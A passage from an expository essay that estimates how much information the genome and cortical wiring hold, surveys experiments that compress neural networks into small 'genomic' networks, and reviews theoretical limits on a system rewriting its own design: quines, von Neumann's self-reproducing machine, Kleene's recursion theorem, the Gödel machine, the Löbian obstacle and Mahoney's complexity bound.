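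In a few places, one fibre made two synapses on the same branch. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Across 17 such pairs, from three animals, the size of the spine heads typically varied by about 8 percent within a pair, while the sizes of all the spines covered a 60-fold range. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, so each synapse could hold about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). With a stricter threshold of 76 percent, the result is 4.5 bits.

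*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives lower values, between 1.9 and 3.4 bits for different groups of spines. It finds 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus and attributes the difference from earlier results to the method of estimating information. At 1.9 to 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses take 24 to 59 terabytes. Adding them therefore lengthens Koulakov's list by at most about 14 percent, if small samples, mostly from animals, are a fair guide to the whole human cortex.

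### Why capacity exceeds what people learn

These figures measure capacity, not what a person has learned. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that counting the possible states of a synapse gives only an upper limit, which an ideal observer could reach by inspecting every synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve its memories reliably through the activity of its neurons, which is harder.

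Synapses also take time to reach a precise new strength. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse which passes on only one signal in ten would have to average over about 1,300 signals to reach the precision they observed, which would take about 22 minutes at one signal a second. The pairs of matching synapses in their study are a small example of wasted capacity, because two synapses that always have the same strength store only one value between them.

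A lifetime may also be too short to fill the space. To use 59 terabytes in 80 years, a brain would have to store nearly 190,000 bits every second. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so someone reading at a normal speed takes in about 20 bits a second, or less than 7 gigabytes in 80 years of nonstop reading. Sights and sounds carry far more information, but people remember very little of their detail. Much of the rest of the wiring pattern comes from inherited rules and chance during growth, not from learning.

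### A worm, a fly and a human

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a full table of which neurons connect to which takes one bit for each of its 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The worm's genome has about 10⁸ base pairs and can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the table, so the genome's size is not a bottleneck for storing the worm's wiring.

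Zador adds that the worm has about 7,000 synapses, and that worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. This similarity would be expected if the genome listed each connection, but a precise growth process could also produce it from general rules.

The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, while the list for the human cortex is tens of billions of times as long as the worm's table. A full table for about 79,000 neurons would fill the human genome. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in the adult fruit fly's brain. At 17 bits per target, the list takes about 850 million bits, compared with about 360 million bits for the fly's genome. Many of those synapses connect the same pairs of neurons, so a list of connected pairs would be shorter. This puts the fly close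 to the point where a list of the brain's wiring no longer fits in the genome.

### Conclusions that hold across the range

| Quantity | Estimate | Method | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw human genome | 775 megabytes | 3.1 billion base pairs at 2 bits each | Most of it may do nothing |
| DNA under selection | about 64 megabytes; other estimates run from 54 to 83 | Comparing mammals, or comparing people | Weak selection is hard to detect, and a letter may hold less than 2 bits |
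| Biochemically active DNA | about 620 megabytes | Laboratory tests of activity | Activity doesn't prove function |
| Brain's share of functional DNA | unknown; 32 megabytes if half | A guess | Most genes serve several organs |
| Information gained in a million generations | at most 75 megabytes | Mathematical limit on selection | Assumes a particular cost and population size; strong selection gains far less |
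| Cortical wiring | about 400 terabytes as a list; 100 if all targets are nearby | 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each | Uncertain counts, and growth rules that the list ignores |
| Synaptic strengths | 24 to 59 terabytes | Spine sizes, at 1.9 to 4.7 bits each | Small samples, mostly from animals |
| Worm wiring | about 11 kilobytes, in a 25-megabyte genome | A full table for 302 neurons | Leaves out the strengths |

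A list of the cortex's connections would be about 130,000 times the size of the genome, even if the whole genome served the brain and each cortical neuron connected only to neurons among its nearest million. No plausible correction to the number of synapses or the functional fraction of the genome closes that gap, so the genomic bottleneck is real for humans.

The DNA's part of the design is under a gigabyte whichever definition of "functional" is right, not counting the machinery of the egg. We don't yet know whether the brain's share of the DNA is nearer 10 megabytes or 100, but Kurzweil's estimate of 25 megabytes is plausible.

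A short rule can specify a large amount of wiring, so the fact that a genome holds less information than a full list of the brain's connections doesn't show that experience supplies the difference. Zador gives the example of a nervous system laid out as a grid, with each neuron connected to its four nearest neighbours. For a billion neurons, the list of connections would take up about 15 gigabytes, but a single short rule produces all of it without any learning.

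## Whether a short design is easier to build from, find or change

If the brain's share of human DNA is about 25 megabytes, the design is millions of times shorter than a list of the cortex's connections. A design that short could help someone redesign a mind in three ways, though one might be true without the others. It might be enough to build a large working network, it might take less searching to find than a long design, and it might be easier to improve once someone has it. Researchers have tested the first possibility directly with artificial networks, but most of the evidence about the other two comes from evolution.

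### A small network that specifies a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could do a task before any learning if all its weights came from a much smaller description. They used two artificial networks. The large one does the task, and the small one, the genomic network, represents the genome and generates the large one's weights.

Each neuron in the large network has a label, a short string of bits that loosely represents the molecules on a cell's surface. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every connected pair produces the entire large network. To find a genomic network that does this well, the researchers repeated a cycle:

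1. Train the large network briefly on its task, starting from random weights in the first cycle.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels alone.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the genomic network's approximations, and start again.

After 500 cycles, they tested a large network produced by the genomic network, with no further training. The table compares its scores with those of an ordinary network after full training. Random guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

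| Task | Compression | Score before training | Ordinary network after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced the score to chance, so the weights' arrangement mattered as well as their distribution. The method also worked for the video game *BeamRider*, where a generated network played almost perfectly from the start, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

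On the photographs, the networks started ahead of ordinary networks but improved at the same rate. Compression did sometimes help with a new task. In a move from photographs to pictures of house numbers, weights from the genomic network were as useful a starting point as a full copy of the trained weights, although the description was 92 times smaller. With only the first layer carried over, the generated version reached 50 percent in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. But carrying over the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch, and so was moving from digits to pictures of clothing. The researchers suspect that the digits were too easy to make a network learn anything general about images.

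They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With ordinary training, it often learned odd solutions, such as sliding along on its back. Cheetahs generated from a description about a fifth of the size ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half. A short description seems to have less room for tricks that work in only one setting.

### What the ratios mean for a brain

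A list of the human cortex's connections is roughly 400,000 times the size of the genome, over a hundred times the best ratio in these experiments. Larger networks can reach higher ratios, so this gap matters less than it seems. Each neuron's label needs 20 bits in a network of a million neurons and 34 bits in a network of ten billion. The smallest possible genomic network therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, while the wiring it specifies grows much faster.

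For the same reason, a high ratio isn't much of an achievement by itself. It depends partly on how many unnecessary weights the large network had. The digit network had 636,010 weights, but a network with no hidden layer needs only 7,850 to score about 92 percent. The genomic network that scored 94 percent had 1,973 weights, about a quarter as many as the network with no hidden layer. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often delete 90 percent of a network's weights with little loss.

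How much an untrained network can do probably depends more on the task than on the amount of compression. At similar compression, the generated networks scored 94 percent on digits and only 56 percent on photographs, although the two tasks also used different kinds of network. These experiments show that short rules can specify networks that work without training. Nobody has shown this for abilities as rich as a newborn animal's, let alone at 400,000-fold compression.

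Lack of room probably doesn't explain why the human genome is short either, since most of it appears to do nothing. A likelier constraint is selection's limited power to maintain functional DNA.

### Rules closer to growth

The labels are the least biological part of the method, because the experimenters simply assign them. A neuron in an embryo has to acquire its identity as it grows. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method from 2023, by Dániel Barabási and colleagues, that makes this cost visible. They write the table of weights W as a product of three smaller tables,

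W = X O Y.

X records how active each gene is in each sending neuron, Y records the same for each receiving neuron, and O holds the wiring rules, which specify how the genes interact. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, O has 400 entries, while X and Y have 40,000 between them. Nearly all of the description therefore specifies the identities of individual neurons rather than the wiring rules.

Cell division and signals between cells do much to turn an embryo's genome into a finished organism. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) therefore treats the organism as a product of both the genome's information and self-organisation during growth. Growth still needs its own rules, but a few can give identities to billions of cells.

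Other methods specify less about each connection. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) set only the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another, and used simulated evolution to adjust these probabilities. The resulting networks could compute and control movement without training. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the genomic network that gives a range of likely values for each weight and then picks one at random. This resembles Kurzweil's account of the brain, in which the genome sets constraints and the details within them are random.

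In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact set of developmental rules had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, whose weights followed a different distribution from those of the grown networks. It didn't include other compact ways of specifying a network, so the advantage may not depend on growth.

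### Searching for a short design

A 25-megabyte design is one of 2^200,000,000 possible strings of that length, a number with about 60 million digits. In his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*, the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum considered what it takes to find such a string. Palermo (2020) quotes his calculation in *Book Review*.

Baum very roughly estimates that evolution went through 10^35 creatures on the way to humans. If each had been a blind guess, they could have covered all strings of at most about 116 bits. Baum puts the program in human DNA at 80 million bits, so evolution must have searched in some better way. He imagines a method that finds the best program of n bits after n⁴ tries. For 80 million bits, that would take about 4 × 10^31 tries, fewer than the 10^35 evolution had.

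The exponent is only an assumption. With n⁵ tries, the same search would need more than 10^39 creatures. If someone could instead check each bit separately, 200 million checks would be enough to find a 25-megabyte design. The number of tries needed to find a design of a given length can therefore vary enormously, depending on how much feedback the search gets along the way.

Evolution gets feedback by hill climbing. It changes one or a few parts of a working design and keeps the change if the result does better. Baum points out that this tests the change in the context of everything else in the design, so credit goes to the right part. Hill climbing works only if many intermediate designs are useful, since selection can't favor a half-finished design that does nothing.

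When Shuvaev and colleagues started from a random genomic network, it generated a nine-layer photograph network that passed no signal through its layers, and training couldn't improve it. They had to begin with an ordinary large network and phase in the genomic network's output. Their search also used far more guidance than evolution has, because in every cycle they calculated how to adjust each weight to reduce the errors.

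Baum thinks evolution also got better at searching. Control genes evolved, including one that in effect means "build an eye here", and evolution could then try out combinations of whole body parts. Sex also helped, by recombining what had evolved in different lineages. These improvements also came from a search that lasted billions of years.

### What compactness costs

Baum accepts that the design of the mind is short, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. He thinks the program works so well on new problems because it is short, and that evolution needed an enormous search to make it short.

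A counting argument supports the link between being short and working on new problems. There are at most 2^n programs of n bits. If m yes-or-no outcomes are random coin tosses, the chance that any of those programs predicts them all is at most 2^(n−m). A 100-bit program that gets 200 outcomes right has almost certainly found a real pattern, since the chance of a lucky fit is at most 1 in 2^100. A program long enough to store all 200 answers could get them right without finding any pattern.

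Baum says in *New Book*, which announces his book, that evolution did most of the computational work of producing the mind, so he expects human-level AI to take much more computing than other authors expect. Hsu (2009) adds in *Eric Baum* that the mind's program also has to be fast. Evolution therefore had to find shortcuts that are both compact and quick to run, which is harder than finding a compact description.

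In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2009) argues that people have no hope of producing a program that understands by repeating evolution's search, which he now puts at 10^44 creatures, or by writing the code by hand. Such a program seems to contain a great many ingenious modules, each at least as hard to work out as a doctoral thesis, and the finished code may be inherently hard to understand. He adds that finding the most concise program that fits some data is typically NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He proposes instead that people and software build the modules together.

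Later AI research has weakened Baum's case. He defines understanding a domain as being able to produce programs quickly for new problems in it. Large language models now do this for many problems, and their developers trained them by gradient descent rather than evolving them or writing their weights by hand. Gradient descent calculates from each error how to adjust every weight, so one trial gives far more guidance than a creature's survival or death. An NP-hard problem can also still have good approximate solutions.

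But language models also learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution's search had produced. Hsu had suggested in 2009 that the best hope for AI was to exploit what nature had already found, perhaps through machine learning guided by paid human workers. Developers avoided much of the search that Baum thought necessary, partly by using the results of evolution's search.

### Inferring difficulty from evolution

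A more optimistic argument is that evolution is evidence that the search is manageable, because if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible long before people achieved it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a selection effect. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the people on that planet would find that evolution had produced them. They would find the same if intelligence evolved almost everywhere, so they may learn nothing from their own existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

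Intelligence could be very unlikely to evolve even if its design is short. A probability of one in 10^1000 corresponds to about 3,300 bits, or a little over 400 bytes. If evolution had to find one particular stretch of that length all at once, with no benefit from getting part of it right, intelligence would be about that rare, even if the other 25 megabytes were all easy to find.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use an example to explain two approaches. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

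Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance given tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people. That makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the effect of learning it.

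The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at the facts. If we instead treat ourselves as a random sample from all intelligent beings (self-sampling), our own evolution is no evidence either way, so we have to look at traits that observers' ancestors didn't need to have.

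Octopuses are evidence of that kind, since their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Because their intelligence evolved separately, it rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. But octopuses and humans both inherited neurons from that ancestor, and perhaps other lucky features that nobody has noticed. Octopus intelligence might also be a kind that doesn't lead to general intelligence, as with chess programs. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should make human-level AI seem more feasible, but is still consistent with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve.

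Even if Earth wasn't unusually lucky, repeating evolution's search would take a huge amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive in animals at any time. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second if the simulation had to finish in a year. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 reached 10^16, and machines have since passed 10^18. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for example by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether that would cut the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

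### Editing a compressed code

A system that redesigns itself already has a working design, so it can start its search from there. How easily it can improve the design depends on what a small change does.

Changing one byte of an uncompressed picture alters one pixel, but the same change to a compressed version can garble everything that follows, because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. Similarly, the genomic network for the digits uses 1,973 numbers to set more than 600,000 weights, so changing one number can shift hundreds of thousands of weights.

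Living things also make one feature do several jobs. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has a genome of about a megabyte. Its cells twist as they grow. When they starve, they stop separating fully and form long, tangled threads. A thread with its ends trapped can't turn, so as it grows it buckles and pushes loops out of the clump. The loops grow fastest where there is most oxygen, so the colony spreads in that direction. An engineer would probably have used oxygen sensors, a way to compare their readings, and propellers, each of which someone could adjust separately. The bacterium needs no oxygen sensor for this, but anyone who wanted to change how it steers would have to change how it grows.

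Having so few parts may make mechanisms like this hard for people to design, but people can write very compact code when they want to. In 2004 a small German team released *.kkrieger*, a 3D shooting game that fits in less than 100 kilobytes because it generates its scenery from short rules. Programmers seldom work this way, since memory is cheap and other people have to maintain the code.

Baum argues that conciseness can make a design easier to vary. The genome doesn't specify the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels of a limb separately. Muscle cells attach to whatever bone they reach, nerves grow towards muscles, and blood vessels towards tissue that lacks oxygen. If a mutation lengthens the bone, the rest adjusts. With four separate plans, a longer bone would be useless unless the other three changed to match. A single mutation can also give a fly legs in place of antennae, or a second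 pair of wings.

So whether a change's effects fit together matters more than how many there are. Growth coordinates them in the limb, but nothing does in the damaged picture file. Even coordination doesn't guarantee an improvement, since Baum's flies with an extra pair of wings can't fly properly. Many mutations produce something recognisable, but selection is still needed to find the few that are improvements.

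Predicting the effect of an edit may be no quicker than trying it. Salamon and colleagues cite a theorem by the computer scientist Manuel Blum that limits how far any general procedure can speed up other computations. They think it suggests that for some physical processes, the fastest known way to predict the outcome may always be to let the process run. They don't claim that brain growth is one of these processes, but if it is, edits would still need testing even if the code were understood.

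### From an ape's brain to a human's

The most relevant evolutionary change is the one that separates humans from chimpanzees. Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* counts 125 million differing base pairs, which implies about 2.6 megabytes of functional differences for the whole body. That count comes from early chimpanzee genomes, and complete ape genomes published in 2025 contain more DNA that doesn't line up between the species, much of it repetitive.

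About half of the functional differences probably arose in the chimpanzees' ancestors after the split, which leaves a little over a megabyte of changes in the human line. Many of those changes affect other organs.

This is good evidence that a modest edit to a working brain can greatly increase what its owners can do. It's weaker evidence that someone could find the next such edit, because evolution took several million years to make this one and tested it over whole lifetimes. Nielsen also concedes that the key to intelligence may be mostly in what the two species share, in which case the human brain could be a minor upgrade. He guesses, though, that the most interesting principles are in what differs between them.

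Baum attributes most of the gap between human and chimpanzee intelligence to what people pass on through language, and so to "better nurturing". If he's right, the genetic differences between the two species mattered mainly because they let people accumulate useful ideas, and further genetic changes of the same size might bring a much smaller gain.

### Selecting among existing variants

People also differ from one another genetically, in thousands of places that each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores. In principle, parents could use these differences to choose among embryos. The expected gain is

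gain = i × r × σ,

where σ is the genetic spread in scores among siblings, r is how well the prediction correlates with the true genetic value, and i is how many standard deviations the best-ranked embryo is above average. For the best of ten embryos, i is about 1.54. Suppose variants whose effects simply add up account for half the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. Then σ is about 7.5 points. A perfect prediction would gain about 11.5 points, and one that captured a twentieth of the genetic variance among siblings would gain about 2.6.

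Repeating the selection over many generations could in theory do far more. If a score depended on 10,000 independent positions, each with two equally common versions, one of which added a point, the average person would have 5,000 points and the standard deviation would be 50. Someone with every favourable version would then be 100 standard deviations above average. Real effects almost certainly stop adding up long before that, but breeders have taken other species well beyond their original range. Since the 1950s they have roughly quadrupled the weight of an eight-week-old meat chicken, and the birds have more leg and heart trouble as a result.

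Choosing among embryos, like other breeding, requires no understanding of how the genetic variants work, only a way to measure the result. For human cognition, the measurement takes years and each generation takes decades. Most of the brain's design is the same in everyone, so selection adjusts that shared design without replacing any of its main parts.

### Recipes and weights

An artificial network's training code is also much shorter than its trained weights. For example, 5,000 lines of code at 25 bytes a line would take up 125 kilobytes, while a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, 16 million times as much. The code mostly specifies how to learn and can't produce the trained weights without the data, so this isn't compression in Shuvaev's sense.

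Developers can therefore redesign a network without understanding its weights. They change the recipe, for example the mixture of data or how much each training step changes the weights, then train again and compare the scores. They can read the recipe because people wrote it, which makes it easier to work with than a genome. They often can't predict what a change will do, but they can try it first on a small network, which may take only hours to train. The result doesn't always hold for a larger network.

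Developers can also pass on what a network has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues do this in each cycle of their method, when the genomic network takes in weights that the large network has just learned. They concede that this is biologically unrealistic, because a genome can't absorb its owner's experience. A developer can do something similar by starting a new model from an old one's weights, or by training it on the old one's output. A machine that redesigns itself could do the same, and would have less need to compress its knowledge into a short design.

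### Where smallness helps

A short design is a clear advantage for building. It's easy to store and copy, and the experiments show that it can be enough to specify a network that works immediately. But self-redesign requires a different and better design, and a short length is almost no help in finding one from scratch. Without feedback, a search can't feasibly find a design of even a few hundred bytes.

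Small size helps more with changing a design that already works, because there are fewer changes to try. A 25-megabyte design has 200 million possible one-bit changes. Trying them all at one test a second would take a little over six years, compared with 100 million years for a 400-terabyte wiring list. The advantage disappears when an improvement needs several changes together. The 25-megabyte design has about 2 × 10^16 pairs of one-bit changes, and testing them all at that rate would take over 600 million years.

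The argument that a small design makes self-redesign possible is strongest for changes to something like a training recipe, where single changes often help and can be tested quickly. It's weakest for the human genome, where testing one change to the brain takes most of a childhood. Large AI models are somewhere in between. If a full training run takes a month and small runs don't predict its result, a developer who can do only one run at a time can test twelve changes a year, however short the recipe is.

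## Whether a system can hold and rewrite its own description

To try out changes to its own design, a system needs a copy of the design to work on. Storing that copy inside the system seems impossible, because a complete description of a machine would have to cover every part of it, including the part that stores the description. The description would then have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Yampolskiy lists a version of this problem among the obstacles to self-improvement. A system that uses all its memory to model itself has none left to record the result, and if it adds memory, it has to model that as well.

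The worry is correct about literal copies, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. The copy alone would be as long as the whole text. John von Neumann found a way around this in the late 1940s while trying to explain how a machine could reproduce.

### Von Neumann's two-part machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of simple parts, which it could pick up and join together. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, go through his solution. The machine has three working units and a tape. Unit A, the constructor, builds whatever a tape describes. Unit B, the copier, duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and unit C controls the other two. The tape describes A, B and C, but not itself. To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

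1. C starts B, which makes two copies of the tape.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy and builds a new A, B and C from loose parts.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine has everything its parent had, including a tape, so it can reproduce too. A follows the tape as instructions, and B copies it as data. Because B makes the new machine's tape by copying, the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions.

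Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. A cell reads its genes to make proteins, and before it divides it copies the whole genome letter by letter, whatever the letters do. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. A cell has an easier job than his machine, which builds its offspring from loose parts. The cell passes on about half of its working machinery, so its genome never has to describe that machinery from scratch.

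### A program that prints itself

The same method works in software. A quine is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. Zhang and colleagues give one in the programming language Python, which also works in this slightly shorter form:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first half of the line stores the text between the quotation marks under the name c. This text is a template in which `%r` marks a gap for another piece of text, in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second half of the line fills the gap in c with c itself and prints the result, which is the whole line again. The program is 41 characters long, but the template has only 21 because it contains a gap in place of its own text.

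With a small addition, the program prints a changed version of itself:

`n = 1; c = 'n = %d; c = %r; print(c %% (n + 1, c))'; print(c % (n + 1, c))`

Here `%d` is a placeholder for a number. Running the line prints the same line with n = 2, running that one prints it with n = 3, and so on. This is a trivial redesign, but the program could make any other change it can compute.

Both programs depend on the Python interpreter, which is far larger than they are and doesn't appear in their descriptions. How much a self-description has to cover therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that including more machinery lets the system change more but requires a longer description. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed self-copying loops that are much simpler than von Neumann's machine because they don't have to be able to build anything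 else.

### The threshold of complication

Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, whereas animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some lineages have become more complicated. He concluded that there is a critical size below which machines can only make simpler machines, but above which they can make others that are equally or more complicated, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

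Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine shows how machines could become more complex. Suppose someone adds a unit D, which does a job unrelated to reproduction, and adds its description to the tape. If a random error then alters the description of D, the machine can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit the altered D. Errors in the descriptions of A, B or C, the units that carry out reproduction, will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Most changes to D will be useless, but selection can keep the few that help.

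Von Neumann never defined complication exactly, but he described it as the "potentiality to do things", which is different from Kolmogorov complexity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. But that length depends heavily on what the machine's surroundings provide, and it is at most 41 characters when Python is available.

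Being able to reproduce isn't enough for growth either. The quine can print itself forever without getting any better. Von Neumann's argument removes one objection to an intelligence explosion, that a machine can never make something more capable than itself. It doesn't show how often a change will improve the machine, or by how much.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem that covers the quine and von Neumann's machine. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always finishes by producing the text of a program. Then there is a program e that behaves identically to f(e) on every input. For example, if f turns any text x into the program "print x", then e prints its own text. In practice, a programmer can write any program as if it had access to its own source code.

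For the proof, let d(u) be the program that first runs u on u's own text, and then runs whatever program comes out. Let v be a program that turns any text u into f(d(u)), and set e = d(v). To run e, a computer first runs v on v's own text. The result is f(d(v)), which is f(e), and the computer then runs that, so e does exactly what f(e) does.

The theorem guarantees that a program can have its own description, but not that it can predict everything it will do. The procedure f has to finish for every program. Some programs never end, so f can't run every program to its end, but it can simulate any program for up to a fixed number of steps, T. By the theorem, some program can therefore examine its own behaviour for up to T steps.

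Yampolskiy's worry about memory is still partly right, because a simulation needs its own time and memory, and a system can't generally find out what it will do before doing it. These limits matter less for redesign, since a designer can test a successor on small problems first.

A system also has to be able to replace its core, the part that does the replacing. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program can do this in three steps without ever editing the code that is running. First, the program stores the new core as inactive data. It then changes the setting for where execution starts, so that the next version runs on the new core. Finally, the new core overwrites the old one.

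### The Gödel machine

A program with access to its own code still needs a way to choose among possible changes. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that requires a mathematical proof before every change. He named it the Gödel machine after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula that refers to itself.

The machine starts with a program for its ordinary tasks and a second program, the proof searcher. The searcher contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the machine's initial code and its environment. They also define the machine's utility, u, as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The searcher systematically tries out methods of proof until it proves a statement of the form

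u(rewrite at time t) > u(don't rewrite at time t).

The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't rewrite itself at time t, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is globally optimal in that sense, provided the axioms are consistent and can express the machine's utility. The machine doesn't need a separate method for improving how it improves itself, because a new proof searcher has to pass the same test, which includes its effect on all later rewrites.

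The guarantee applies only to rewrites the machine makes, and it might never make one. Its proofs are also only as reliable as its axioms about the world. People can rarely prove in advance that a useful change will help. For example, nobody can prove that a new mixture of training data will produce a better language model, but developers can train one and test it. Zhang and colleagues note that later self-modifying systems, including some named after the Gödel machine, test their changes on benchmarks instead.

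### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems cost

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, cannot prove some true statements. Some rewrites might therefore be worth making even though the machine can never prove that they are. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour meets a given standard. Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that no evaluator can recognise improvements correctly in all cases. But a machine doesn't have to judge every possible program, and programmers routinely prove properties of particular programs that they wrote to be easy to check.

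Löb's theorem, from 1955, is a bigger problem for a long series of rewrites. Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true" could also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 what this means for a machine that builds successors. Suppose the machine acts only when it has proved an action safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. It can't list the successor's future actions, because the successor will find proofs that the machine hasn't found. It has to reason in general terms that any action the successor takes will be safe because the successor will have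 proved it safe. This assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true, which the machine can't prove.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor can only approve one with even weaker axioms. If the first machine has a hundred extra axioms, each guaranteeing that the system below it is sound, the extra axioms run out after a hundred generations.

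A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty when a rewrite includes a new proof searcher whose decisions it can't work out in advance. Simpler rewrites don't raise this difficulty, because the machine can prove that a new routine always gives the same output as the old one, only faster, without proving that the output is right.

Later work replaced certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with arbitrarily small error. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to treat its own later estimates as reliable. The method is far too slow to use, and it doesn't provide a guarantee about a particular successor.

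Too much trust can also be a problem. Yampolskiy describes the procrastination paradox, in which a machine keeps postponing a change because making it later seems just as good as making it now. If every version reasons this way, none ever makes the change.

The Löbian obstacle doesn't affect a designer who is willing to rely on tests. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, and companies train new AI models without proving that the models' reasoning is sound. But relying on tests means accepting some risk with every rewrite. If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of completing a hundred rewrites without such a fault is about 37 percent. Yampolskiy also worries about errors accumulating, because those that do no harm at first are hard to detect and later versions may build on them.

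### Mahoney's bound

A different argument is that a system can't add much to its own design without outside help. Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, included it in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI. He listed arguments for and against the possibility of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He argued, much as Kurzweil did, that the genome is small enough for people to understand their own code, but he also wrote that no program can output a program of greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own.

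The second claim is not quite true. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes and accepts a counterexample from a message by Peter de Blanc. Each machine in a series builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, like the second Python program above. The series never repeats, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so eventually one must produce a successor more complex than itself.

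Mahoney later proved how slowly this can happen, as Yampolskiy reports. He considered an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program outputs the next and each is better than the last at reaching a fixed goal. To produce the nth program, one can start with P₁, run it, run its output, and continue for n − 1 rounds. The instructions for this consist of P₁, the number n and a short loop, so

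K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + small terms.

For the millionth version, log₂ n is about 20, so all the rewrites together can add only about 20 bits, plus small terms for the loop and for marking where the number n ends. In the Python example, the millionth version differs from the first only in the value of n.

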